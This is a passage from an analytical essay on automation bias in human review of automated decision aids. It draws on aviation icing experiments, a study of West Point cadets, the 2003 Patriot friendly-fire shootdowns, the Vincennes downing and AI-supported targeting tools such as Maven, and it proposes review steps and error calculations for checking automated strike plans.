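The unaided pilots faced the same kinds of ice, so a harder problem can't easily explain the 89 percent. Pilots did much worse with wrong information than with none. The exact size of the effect is less certain. Bragg and colleagues give these percentages as an example, on a chart that doesn't identify the display. The unrounded figure, 88.89 percent, is also what eight pilots out of nine would produce, so it may come from a small number of approaches. But Bragg and colleagues also say that performance fell below the unaided level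 with both displays.

### How often an aid can be wrong and still help

These figures allow a calculation that the Tomahawk results don't. If the icing aid is wrong in a share *q* of approaches, pilots who use it will stall as often as unaided pilots when

18 × (1 − *q*) + 89 × *q* = 30,

which makes *q* about 0.17. On these numbers, the aid reduces stalls only if it is right at least 83 percent of the time. At the 70 percent reliability in the experiment, pilots with the aid would stall in about 39 percent of approaches, compared with 30 percent for pilots without it. They would be safer if somebody switched it off.

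The monitoring aid was right more often, and students who had it averaged 88.7 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.7 for students without it. On the 88 events where its instructions were correct, it raised accuracy from 82 to 94 percent. On the 12 events where it failed, accuracy fell from 99 to 47 percent. The gain and the loss would cancel out if the aid failed in about 20 percent of events.

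The similarity of the two thresholds is a little surprising for such different tasks, and may be a coincidence. Both calculations also assume that people would follow the aid just as readily however often it failed. Neither threshold applies directly to Tomahawk, because a stall and a badly chosen missile have different consequences. Still, if half of the advice had been wrong, as in Cummings and Guerlain's test, either aid would have been far past the point where it stops helping.

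### Showing the problem or giving the answer

Sarter and Schroeder found that inaccurate information was especially harmful when it came as a command or when the icing condition was unfamiliar. They concluded that status displays may be better than command displays in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues think a command display may suit a problem that needs an immediate response, such as a stall, even at the risk of some wrong actions. They favour the status display if the pilot has more time or a wrong action would have very severe consequences.

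A Tomahawk operator usually has minutes to decide, and a wrong choice can waste a missile or leave an important target standing. By this reasoning, the operator should have something like a status display. The matrix without circles is a status display, while the black circle is closer to a mild command. The icing results therefore support the decision to leave the circles out of the simulator. With nine pilots in each group, however, the evidence that commands are worse than status information is weaker than the evidence that wrong information does harm.

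*Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) found a similar difference in a military targeting experiment. Its 18 participants paired friendly units with enemy targets, a task much like choosing a missile. They worked with several kinds of automation, and also by hand as a baseline. Reliable automation made them faster. When a generally reliable aid was wrong, it reduced accuracy more if it had recommended a decision than if it had only organised the information. With a less reliable aid, both kinds of help harmed performance.

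Cummings and Mitchell based their estimates of operator capacity on a four-drone simulation that also compared several levels of automation. But its waiting times show how well people kept up with their drones, not whether they would overrule bad advice.

Flight planning is closer to the StrikeView task, because the computer can propose a route that is permissible but poor. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, worried that such tools often rely on incomplete models and so may fail in situations their designers did not anticipate. They tested 30 airline pilots on different versions of a planner. In some versions the pilots worked out their own routes, so they could be compared with pilots who received a suggested one.

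Cummings reports that 40 percent of the pilots, a minority, deferred to the computer's plan when it was poor. If that percentage describes only the pilots who automatically received a suggestion, and they made up a third of the sample, it amounts to four people. A companion report, *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan routes as part of their job. It considers whether computer suggestions could be beneficial or adverse depending on the circumstances, which is a better question than whether people generally trust the computer too much.

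### West Point cadets and their first answers

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten more aircraft with a time limit of seven or ten seconds.

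In most rounds, the cadets received advice after answering and could then keep or change their answer. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

This design has a good control because each cadet's first answer records their judgment before the advice. If they switched from the right answer to the wrong one, the advice is the likely cause. The control isn't quite complete, because cadets couldn't change their answers in the rounds without advice, so nobody knows how many would have done so on second thoughts.

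Kahn and colleagues counted automation bias only in the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the advice. They report that cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for 702 university-educated civilians aged 25 or younger from nine countries. These percentages seem low partly because the denominators include trials in which the AI was right. For only the trials with wrong advice, their statistical model predicts 8.3 percent for cadets (95% interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 percent for civilians (15.0 to 21.3).

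Wrong advice swayed some cadets, but fewer of them than civilians. Kahn and colleagues think military education and experience with AI may be the reason, though they acknowledge they cannot prove it. Their model gives little support to the explanation about AI experience, because its index of each person's knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice.

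Skill at the task is another possible explanation. Civilians identified only 52 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, about what guessing would produce, while cadets identified 77 percent. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to take advice from somebody who claims they can. The model adjusts for practice scores and still finds a difference between the groups, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The civilians also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed it.

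The human analyst provides a comparison that the Tomahawk experiment lacked. Cadets changed their answers about as often for the analyst as for the AI, and the small difference among civilians was not significant either. These rates combine right and wrong advice, but they suggest that much of the apparent deference to a machine may be deference to any adviser. The students in the Tomahawk experiment might have followed the circles on the matrix just as readily if a chief petty officer had drawn them by hand.

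### What people say they would do

Many surveys only ask people how they feel about AI or what they would do in an imagined situation. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier surveys by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, which found that military respondents trusted AI in theory but were cautious about how to use and oversee it. Similarly, the cadets were enthusiastic about the benefits of AI, but slightly more of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people.

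Another simulator experiment with pilots shows why such answers are weak evidence about real decisions. According to Aviation Today, the researchers reminded the pilots before the flight that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. During the flight, the alerting system displayed a false fire message, and virtually all the pilots shut down the engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

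The aircraft-identification task is better evidence than an opinion survey, because cadets had to look at a picture and commit to an answer within seconds. But they did one thing at a time, and nothing happened if they were wrong. In the monitoring study, students had to keep steering while they checked the gauges, and they followed wrong instructions 65 percent of the time. Different people and tasks could explain much of the gap between that figure and the cadets' 8 percent. Another likely reason is that the cadets had formed an opinion before the advice arrived. The black circles were on the students' matrix from the start, so a student could adopt the computer's answer without working out their own.

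### Counting rejected advice

People can also trust an aid too little. Algorithm aversion means rejecting an algorithm's advice in favour of one's own judgement, sometimes despite evidence that the algorithm does better. The StrikeView participants who refused to use the automatic search may have shown it. Kahn and colleagues give a much more serious example from 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

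In their own experiment, Kahn and colleagues report algorithm aversion in 44.4 percent of trials for cadets and 45.1 percent for civilians, and conclude that people were far more likely to reject good advice than to follow bad advice. These figures are probably much too high. They count someone as following the advice only if that person switches answers to match it. The total for cadets, 516 trials, is about the number of easier rounds in which they should have received AI advice, which suggests that it includes rounds in which the AI agreed with them. If so, a cadet who was right, learned that the AI agreed, and kept the same answer was counted as averse to algorithms.

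To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose the AI was right in half of the 516 trials (258) and 77 percent of the cadets' first answers were right, as in practice. Kahn and colleagues count 229 cases of aversion, which would leave 29 switches.

| Cadet's first answer | Trials with correct advice | Switched | Kept first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, so the advice agreed | 199 | 0 | 199 |
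| Wrong, so the advice disagreed | 59 | 29 | 30 |
| Total | 258 | 29 | 229 |

On these assumptions, the cadets rejected correct advice in only 30 of the trials where it told them something new. That is still about half of those trials, so the cadets may well have been too stubborn. But the estimate depends heavily on how often their first answers were right. The published percentages can't show whether cadets and civilians were equally averse, and they don't support the claim that aversion was more common than bias, because they include agreement with the AI as rejection of it.

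Even when participants really did reject the advice, this need not have been a mistake in judgement. The advice was right only half the time, which is no better than guessing between two possible answers. Participants didn't know this, but they also had no record of the algorithm performing well. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish distrust of the algorithm from participants' confidence in their own first answers.

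### Expertise, reliability and explanations

Professional pilots were still susceptible to automation bias in these experiments. Commercial pilots stalled more often with inaccurate icing information than with none. Aviation Today also describes a separate experiment in which 75 percent of crews with an automatic, sensor-driven checklist shut down an engine, compared with 25 percent of crews with a paper one. Experience with the particular situation may help more than years in the job, since wrong icing information did the most harm when the condition was unfamiliar. Naval operators might therefore be better than students at noticing an odd fuel reading, but no better at assessing a kind of forecast they have never had to judge.

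A more reliable aid can also make each failure more dangerous. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. The targeting experiment by Rovira's group fits this pattern, since wrong decisions from the more reliable aid were especially harmful compared with wrong information. This doesn't mean designers should prefer a less reliable aid, because it can still cause more errors overall. If people followed 80 percent of the wrong recommendations from an aid that errs once in 100 cases, and 40 percent of those from an aid that errs ten times in 100, the first aid would cause 0.8 errors per 100 cases and the second would cause 4.

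Knowing that an aid can fail is not enough to prevent errors of commission. In *Automation*, students thought the aid gave the right instruction about 82 percent of the time, below its actual 94 percent, yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions. As one would expect, those who thought the aid made more mistakes followed fewer of its wrong instructions (r = −0.44). The report mistakenly describes this result in reverse, as if greater trust in the aid went with fewer errors, and calls the overall pattern somewhat contradictory.

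People who know only a system's overall reliability can't tell which of its recommendations to doubt. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a display that showed continual updates of the icing system's confidence in its own performance. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches. Half the pilots had this display, and the other half knew only the system's overall reliability. Pilots with the display stalled less often, estimated the system's accuracy better, and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

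This approach might help a Tomahawk operator if the software has an old position report or a doubtful fuel reading. It would not have helped the students much. The recommendation they received was wrong because the ranking formula could not use the relevant intelligence, so a confidence score from the same formula would probably have stayed high. Pilots also get quick feedback from the aircraft when a response fails, while a retargeting operator may not discover a bad choice until the missile can no longer turn back.

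Explanations could help people check a recommendation, but they can also make it more persuasive. According to Kahn and colleagues, a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti found that the most effective designs encourage people to think critically and check the advice independently, while explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. None of the experiments described here tested advice from a language model, which can give fluent reasons for a wrong recommendation as easily as for a right one.

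Simply telling people to verify has worked poorly. A second experiment in *Automation* used the same simulator with 144 students, some alone and some in pairs. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction did not reduce errors of commission, and neither did a second crew member or training that told students they must verify everything. Training about automation bias did reduce these errors. Students who learned about the two kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. They still followed more than two in five, and the training did not affect how many events they missed.

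## Reviewing an automated strike plan

Telling students to verify every instruction did not stop them from following wrong ones, so a person reviewing a strike plan probably needs more specific directions. These five steps draw on the experiments and on what the US Army learned from its Patriot missiles in 2003:

1. Identify what the algorithm could not know.
2. Check the hard constraints separately from the ranking.
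3. Form a view before seeing the recommendation.
4. Look for evidence against the recommendation.
5. Approve, amend or reject the plan within a stated time.

None of the experiments tested the whole sequence, and the support for some steps is thin.

### What the reviewer does at each step

Developers know what goes into a ranking, so they can list in advance what it leaves out. For the students' black circles, the most important entry would have been intelligence reports. The reviewer then only has to check whether anything on the list has changed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes what happens without such a list. A series of tests had shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified what its radar detected, but this information never reached operator training. The list takes time to prepare before the strike but very little time to use during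 it. The claim that operators with a list would catch more mistakes is an inference, and developers can't list a gap they haven't noticed.

Software should check hard constraints, such as fuel, guidance and warhead, because checking 100 assignments by hand at five seconds each would take more than eight minutes. It should show the result separately from the ranking. A planner who sees only one overall score may mistake a plan without violations for a good plan, but the bridge and power station example showed that such a plan can be very bad. The argument for separating the two is logical, not experimental. A checker that reads the same faulty fuel figure as the planning software will still pass the same faulty assignment. The reviewer also has to apply any rule that the software lacks, such as a ban on striking a launcher beside a hospital.

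The reviewer should choose before looking at the computer's choice. The West Point cadets did this and seldom switched to a wrong answer, but their task was so different from the Tomahawk students' that the comparison is suggestive at best. A retargeting display could hide the ranking until the operator marks a missile. For a plan with 100 missions, which nobody could redo in a few minutes, the reviewer can write down beforehand which missions the plan must cover and which to give up first. A planner who had done this would have looked for the power station and found it uncovered. Choosing first uses up some of the time that the ranking saved, and it may make reviewers stubborn about their first answer.

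Looking for contrary evidence means asking what fact would make the recommendation wrong, then searching for that fact. Hawley (2017) reports in *Patriot Wars* that after 2003 the Army began teaching Patriot trainees to query the system to confirm or disconfirm its classifications, but he doesn't report whether they now catch more errors. Asking a colleague who is looking at the same software output adds little, because both may be relying on the same mistake. Asking headquarters is better, but it may take a minute or more, and a chat reply may be mixed in with the kind of routine messages that distracted the Navy participants.

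The time limit should be based on the missile's deadline, and everyone should know whether the missile turns or stays on course if the limit expires without a decision. A limit can be too short to be useful, and several StrikeView participants said they could not think clearly in their last ninety seconds. The options should include "amend" because a plan with one bad assignment may still be worth keeping. The StrikeView participant with the best score after the priorities reversed had changed only two missiles. Any amendment needs a new constraint check, since moving one missile can leave another mission uncovered.

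Here is how an operator might apply these steps to the surface-to-air missile launcher if the earliest of the three candidates' deadlines is six minutes away.

| Time | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00–0:30 | Check what the software left out | It has not used the latest intelligence report |
| 0:30–1:00 | Read the constraint check and apply the rules of engagement | All three candidates are permissible |
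| 1:00–2:00 | Choose with the ranking hidden | The runway missile |
| 2:00–3:30 | Reveal the ranking and look for evidence against it | The software prefers the loitering missile, but the report predicts a second launcher in the north |
| 3:30–4:00 | Decide | Reject the recommendation and send the runway missile |

Two minutes remain to prepare and send the order. An operator who accepted the recommendation after one minute would have finished three minutes sooner, and each missile flies about 27 miles in that time.

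### When review reduces errors

A reviewer can also make things worse by overriding good recommendations. Let *r* be the share of recommendations that are correct, *a* the chance that the reviewer accepts a wrong one, and *b* the chance that the reviewer overrides a right one. If rejecting a wrong recommendation always leads to a right choice, the share of decisions that end up wrong is

(1 − *r*)*a* + *rb*.

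The table uses *r* = .95, so approving everything gives an error rate of 5 percent.

| Reviewer | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice overridden | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 5.0% | 0% | 5.0% |
| *a* = .40, *b* = .02 | 2.0% | 1.9% | 3.9% |
| *a* = .90, *b* = .02 | 4.5% | 1.9% | 6.4% |

With *b* at .02, review reduces errors only if the reviewer catches more than 38 percent of the wrong recommendations (*a* below .62). The students in the flight simulator followed 65 percent of wrong instructions, so a reviewer who was equally compliant would cause slightly more errors than approving everything. The requirement gets harder to meet as the software improves. If *r* is .99, a reviewer who overrides 2 percent of the right recommendations causes nearly twice as many errors as approving everything, even after catching every wrong one.

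Forming a view before seeing the advice can increase total error. Suppose it lowers *a* from .60 to .40 but makes reviewers more attached to their own answers, raising *b* from .02 to .04. By the same calculation, total error rises from 4.9 to 5.8 percent. Experiments on when people should see advice therefore need to count both kinds of mistake.

The formula assumes that rejecting a wrong plan always leads to a right one, which can overstate the benefit of review. If the reviewer in the middle row of the table finds the right alternative only half the time, total error is 5.4 percent, and the review no longer helps.

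It is less generous in treating all errors as equally bad. Suppose that approving a wrong recommendation puts a missile into a hospital, while overriding a right one means using a somewhat less suitable missile. If the hospital is ten times as bad, approving everything costs 0.05 × 10 = 0.50 units per decision, and even the reviewer who accepts 90 percent of wrong advice brings the cost down to 0.45 + 0.019 = 0.469. A poor reviewer may be well worth having where the worst mistakes are this lopsided. (The real ratio could be far above ten, and it is a moral judgement that no experiment can supply.)

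### Why approval rates reveal little

A commander who monitors reviewers by counting their approvals could easily miss the difference between a useful reviewer and a harmful one in a few dozen decisions. The approval rate is *r*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *r*)*a*, which is 95.1 percent for the useful reviewer in the table and 97.6 percent for the harmful one. Somebody who rejected one recommendation in twenty at random would approve 95 percent, almost the same as the useful reviewer, but would get 9.5 percent of decisions wrong.

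Trainers can measure *a* directly by inserting plans they know to be wrong into an exercise and counting how many the reviewer catches. If the true detection rate were only 90 percent, the chance of catching 28 out of 28 would be .9²⁸, or 5.2 percent, and the chance of catching 29 out of 29 would be 4.7 percent. Showing with 95 percent confidence that detection is above 90 percent therefore takes 29 planted errors with no misses, or 46 with one miss. A score of 9 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate as low as about 61 percent.

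The trainers also need correct plans, or a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. To show with the same confidence that *b* is below 2 percent, a reviewer must approve all of 149 correct plans. The planted errors should vary, because catching 29 wrong warheads doesn't show that a reviewer would notice a plan that is valid but inferior, or one that ignores the latest report.

Whether reviewers expect errors matters as much as how many errors the test contains. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how military software development contributes to accidents, describes sea tests of the US Navy's Aegis air-defence system in which threats came only from a predictable area. Crews could also tell that something was about to happen when aircraft left the test area. Reviewers who know that an exercise contains faults will search harder than on an ordinary watch, so the measured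 detection rate is probably near the highest to expect in service. Spreading the errors among correct plans makes them harder to anticipate, but if one plan in twenty is wrong, a test with 29 errors requires 580 plans.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, made a similar recommendation after the Patriot shootdowns. According to Hawley's 2007 report, the board wanted crews to train on confusing scenarios "that contain unbriefed surprises." Planting errors in exercises is safer than planting them in a live operation, where a missed error could become an order unless a reliable lock prevented it.

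### The 2003 Patriot shootdowns

Patriot crews reviewed a computer's decisions in a real war, though they were judging warnings of incoming missiles instead of strike plans. Cummings and her co-authors attributed the crews' failure to veto two launches partly to automation bias. In her own paper on accountability, Cummings places the events in a "2004 war with Iraq," but both shootdowns happened during the invasion in March and April 2003. She also gives the crews ten seconds to veto, but about 15 in her paper with Mitchell and Sheridan. The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown found that the Patriot crew had about one minute.

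That inquiry's summary, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), gives the fullest account of the first shootdown. The Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, flying straight at the battery. The Patriot crew queried the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which should reply automatically. It didn't, probably because its power supply had failed, and the airmen may have had no cockpit warning of the failure. The Patriot crew then fired, in compliance with the rules of engagement, and killed both airmen.

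The battery's crew had little contrary evidence. The programmed description of an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world, so it was broad enough to fit a descending jet. The battery hadn't loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture.

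The crew could have waited, and the Ministry of Defence concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would have been dangerous if the target had been a real missile, so one can't simply call the decision biased. But Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on false alarms, which made any crew less likely to look for a reason to hold fire.

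About ten days later, Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, but the sequence of errors was different. Hawley recounts in *Patriot Wars* that after the Tornado shootdown, commanders had put the launchers on standby so that people would get a second look before anything fired. Radar interference then produced the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, who was in charge at the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and its interceptor found the F/A-18 while searching for the ballistic missile.

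The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that US Central Command found that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. *Machine Failing* explains that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could produce false tracks, so the three sites may have shared a single error, and their agreement may not have been strong confirmation.

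The table separates the causes of the two shootdowns.

| Cause | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the software | The crew had learned to trust its classifications | Commanders kept automatic mode in use after the first shootdown |
| Poor data and displays | Broad criteria, no IFF reply and no wider air picture | A false missile track |
| Training | Little practice with false alarms | The tactical director didn't know, or forgot, that "ready" would cause a launch |
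| Time | About one minute | No further decision between "ready" and the launch |

The immediate failure in the F/A-18 case was that the tactical director didn't know what his own order would do. He may well have believed the false track was real, but he had not yet decided to fire, so automation bias explains little of the final step. A reviewer needs to know exactly what each command will do, and a display should separate preparing a weapon from releasing it.

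Experts disagree about how much a better crew could have helped. Hawley's 2007 report names automation bias and says that inexperienced people often held key positions, although he traces these problems to decisions that developers, trainers and commanders made years before. An Army briefing in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) adds that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened some situation-awareness skills. *Machine Failing* puts more blame on software development. It argues that even experienced crews would have had too little time and information to overrule the classifications, and that developers didn't test whether people could do this job until it was too late to change the basic design. This seems right about the Tornado's missing IFF reply, but less convincing about the tactical director, since training could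 have taught him what "ready" meant in automatic mode.

The two mistakes were among 11 US Patriot engagements, so 18 percent of the engagements hit friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board's summary report (2005) helps explain how this could happen with software that was right about nearly every flight. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in 30 days, while Patriot faced nine enemy ballistic missiles. If the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. A crew told that the software is right 99.99 percent of the time would trust it far too much. The reviewer needs to know *r*, the share of the software's alarms that are right, which is only .69 in this example.

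A list of known faults might have helped the Tornado crew most, since testers had already found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. It could have included a warning that a missing IFF reply was weak evidence of an enemy, because the IFF equipment had performed poorly in many exercises. It is uncertain whether a Patriot crew could have used the list within a minute.

### Crews that overrule correct data

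The USS Vincennes's downing of an Iranian airliner, which killed 290 people, is a standard example of the opposite error. The ship's Aegis system correctly showed a civilian airliner climbing, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) contrasts the case with Patriot. The Army's written guidance made automatic engagement Patriot's default, while the Navy gave several sailors the task of identifying each radar track and trained them to expect equipment failures.

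The crew probably did not deliberately reject the computer's answer. The display gave the aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare successive readings in their heads or on paper. An engineer who had served in Vietnam had argued unsuccessfully for a rate-of-change indicator in the mid-1970s. *Machine Failing* also describes evidence that Aegis had reassigned the airliner's track number. When the crew asked about the old number, the computer may have given them accurate data about a different plane, a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier.

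The case is therefore weak evidence that people distrusted the algorithm, and better evidence that reviewers should be shown what has changed, including any change the software made by itself. The same problem would arise if planning software swapped two missiles in a strike plan after someone had checked it, without notifying them.

### Making the reviewer answer for the decision

Reviewers may not use even good information if the decision doesn't seem to be theirs. Cummings argues that a computer can become a "moral buffer" between people and the harm they cause. Weapons that fly 1,000 miles already put the victims out of sight. An operator who also treats the software as a legitimate authority can easily think that the computer made the decision. She worries that commanders will then retarget missiles in minutes without the deliberation that went into older strikes, which took months to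 plan. She makes the same argument about hospital software that predicts when further treatment is futile. It is meant to inform a doctor's decision to end life support, but staff under pressure could treat its prediction as the decision.

Some of her evidence is indirect. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, 70 percent of participants refused to give electric shocks to a person they could see, compared with 35 percent when the person was out of sight. This supports the claim about distance, but the authority giving the orders was a person, not a computer. In an interview study, 29 male computer science students tended to hold computers at least partly responsible for errors, but this concerns blame after an error, not how carefully people check a computer's output beforehand.

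The most relevant study Cummings cites is a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. People who had to justify their strategies and results in a flight simulation made fewer errors of omission and commission, and did better overall. This result is more encouraging than those from adding a warning or a second crew member. Cummings also suggests involving as few people as possible in each decision, because people tend to make less effort when a group shares the responsibility.

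Accountability for a strike plan could mean that one named reviewer writes a sentence explaining each decision, including approvals. If only rejections required an explanation, approving would be easier than rejecting. Writing the sentence might take 20 seconds, which is negligible for a plan made the day before but a significant delay when several targets emerge at once.

Accountability can also be unfair. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case because he did not stop the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought this was unwarranted and obviously hindsight, because he believed the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Punishing reviewers for faults they could not have found might only teach them to override more good recommendations or leave the decision to someone else. It makes more sense to hold them responsible for using the evidence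 and time they had.

### When speed saves lives

Patriot's success against real missiles is the best argument for letting software act quickly. In 2003, Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none caused damage or loss of life. The Defense Science Board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable one. Hawley, who has spent decades warning about Patriot's automatic mode, accepts that near-autonomous operation is clearly necessary against a large salvo, because people controlling each shot could be overwhelmed.

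Tight control has drawbacks even when it seems sensible. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force allowed Patriot units to fire only with its specific authorisation, although there is often too little time to get it when a ballistic missile is incoming. According to Hawley, this effectively took Patriot out of the fight. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody found out how many people might have died because of the restriction.

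The time available for review varies more in offensive strikes. A plan to hit fixed targets the next morning leaves time for every step of a review, but a plan to hit a launcher that is preparing to fire at an aircraft may not. The useful reviewer with *a* = .40 and *b* = .02 lowers the error rate from 5 to 3.9 percent. If all errors count equally, that gain disappears once the delay makes more than about 1.1 percent of decisions too late. Some reviews could easily cause that many late decisions when the operator has only two minutes.

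A crew could agree in advance which targets justify a shorter review. If the target is a launcher about to fire, the operator might see the recommendation at once, check only the hard constraints and the list of missing information, and decide within a minute. The operator would then lose the protection of forming a view before seeing the recommendation. A commander in a hurry could also abuse the shorter review by describing almost any target as urgent.

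### What is public about AI-supported targeting

Software now helps armed forces find targets as well as match weapons to them. The US military uses the Maven Smart System to identify targets with computer vision, machine learning and combined data, according to the 2026 paper by Kahn and colleagues that reports the West Point study. Before 2026, one Army corps reportedly used the system with 20 people to match a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. But some of those 2,000 people presumably learned things about the targets as they worked, and an officer who receives only the finished product doesn't learn them.

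In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven extensively to get information to senior commanders for decision in minutes instead of the hours or days it once took. Kahn and colleagues say such software was a key part of how the United States attacked thousands of Iranian targets in a short period.

Their account describes the speed of the process much better than it describes the review. It leaves out whether commanders saw several options or one recommendation, what contrary evidence they were shown, how long they spent on each target, and how often they rejected what they were shown. It also gives no error rate for the recommendations, no results from tests with planted errors, and no indication that Maven assigned or redirected Tomahawks. Secrecy is common in this field. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot and the Army's inquiries into the shootdowns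 are classified.

These missing numbers make a large difference. Suppose software produces 2,000 recommendations and 5 percent of them, or 100, are wrong. A reviewer who accepts 40 percent of the wrong ones lets 40 through, while one who accepts 90 percent lets 90 through. The speed of the campaign would look the same in both cases.

Israel used software called Lavender in Gaza to search databases of suspected combatants and generate recommendations. Initial reports said that its operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably wrong and that the controversy was really about the level of confidence that commanders accepted. If they are right, the important decision came before any individual review, because a reviewer who carefully follows a permissive standard will still approve many wrong targets.

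Some government rules on human oversight mention automation bias by name. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy by October 2024. It asks states to train the people who use or approve such systems "to mitigate the risk of automation bias." A provisional text from a United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons, dated May 2025, calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias as far as possible.

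The passages that Kahn and colleagues quote from these texts set no minimum review time and no detection rate that reviewers must reach. Patriot's history shows how little a general requirement can mean. Air-defence systems had operated for roughly 20 years under a rule of "positive human control" that, according to Hawley, nobody had clearly defined. In practice, he writes, it could amount to little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station."
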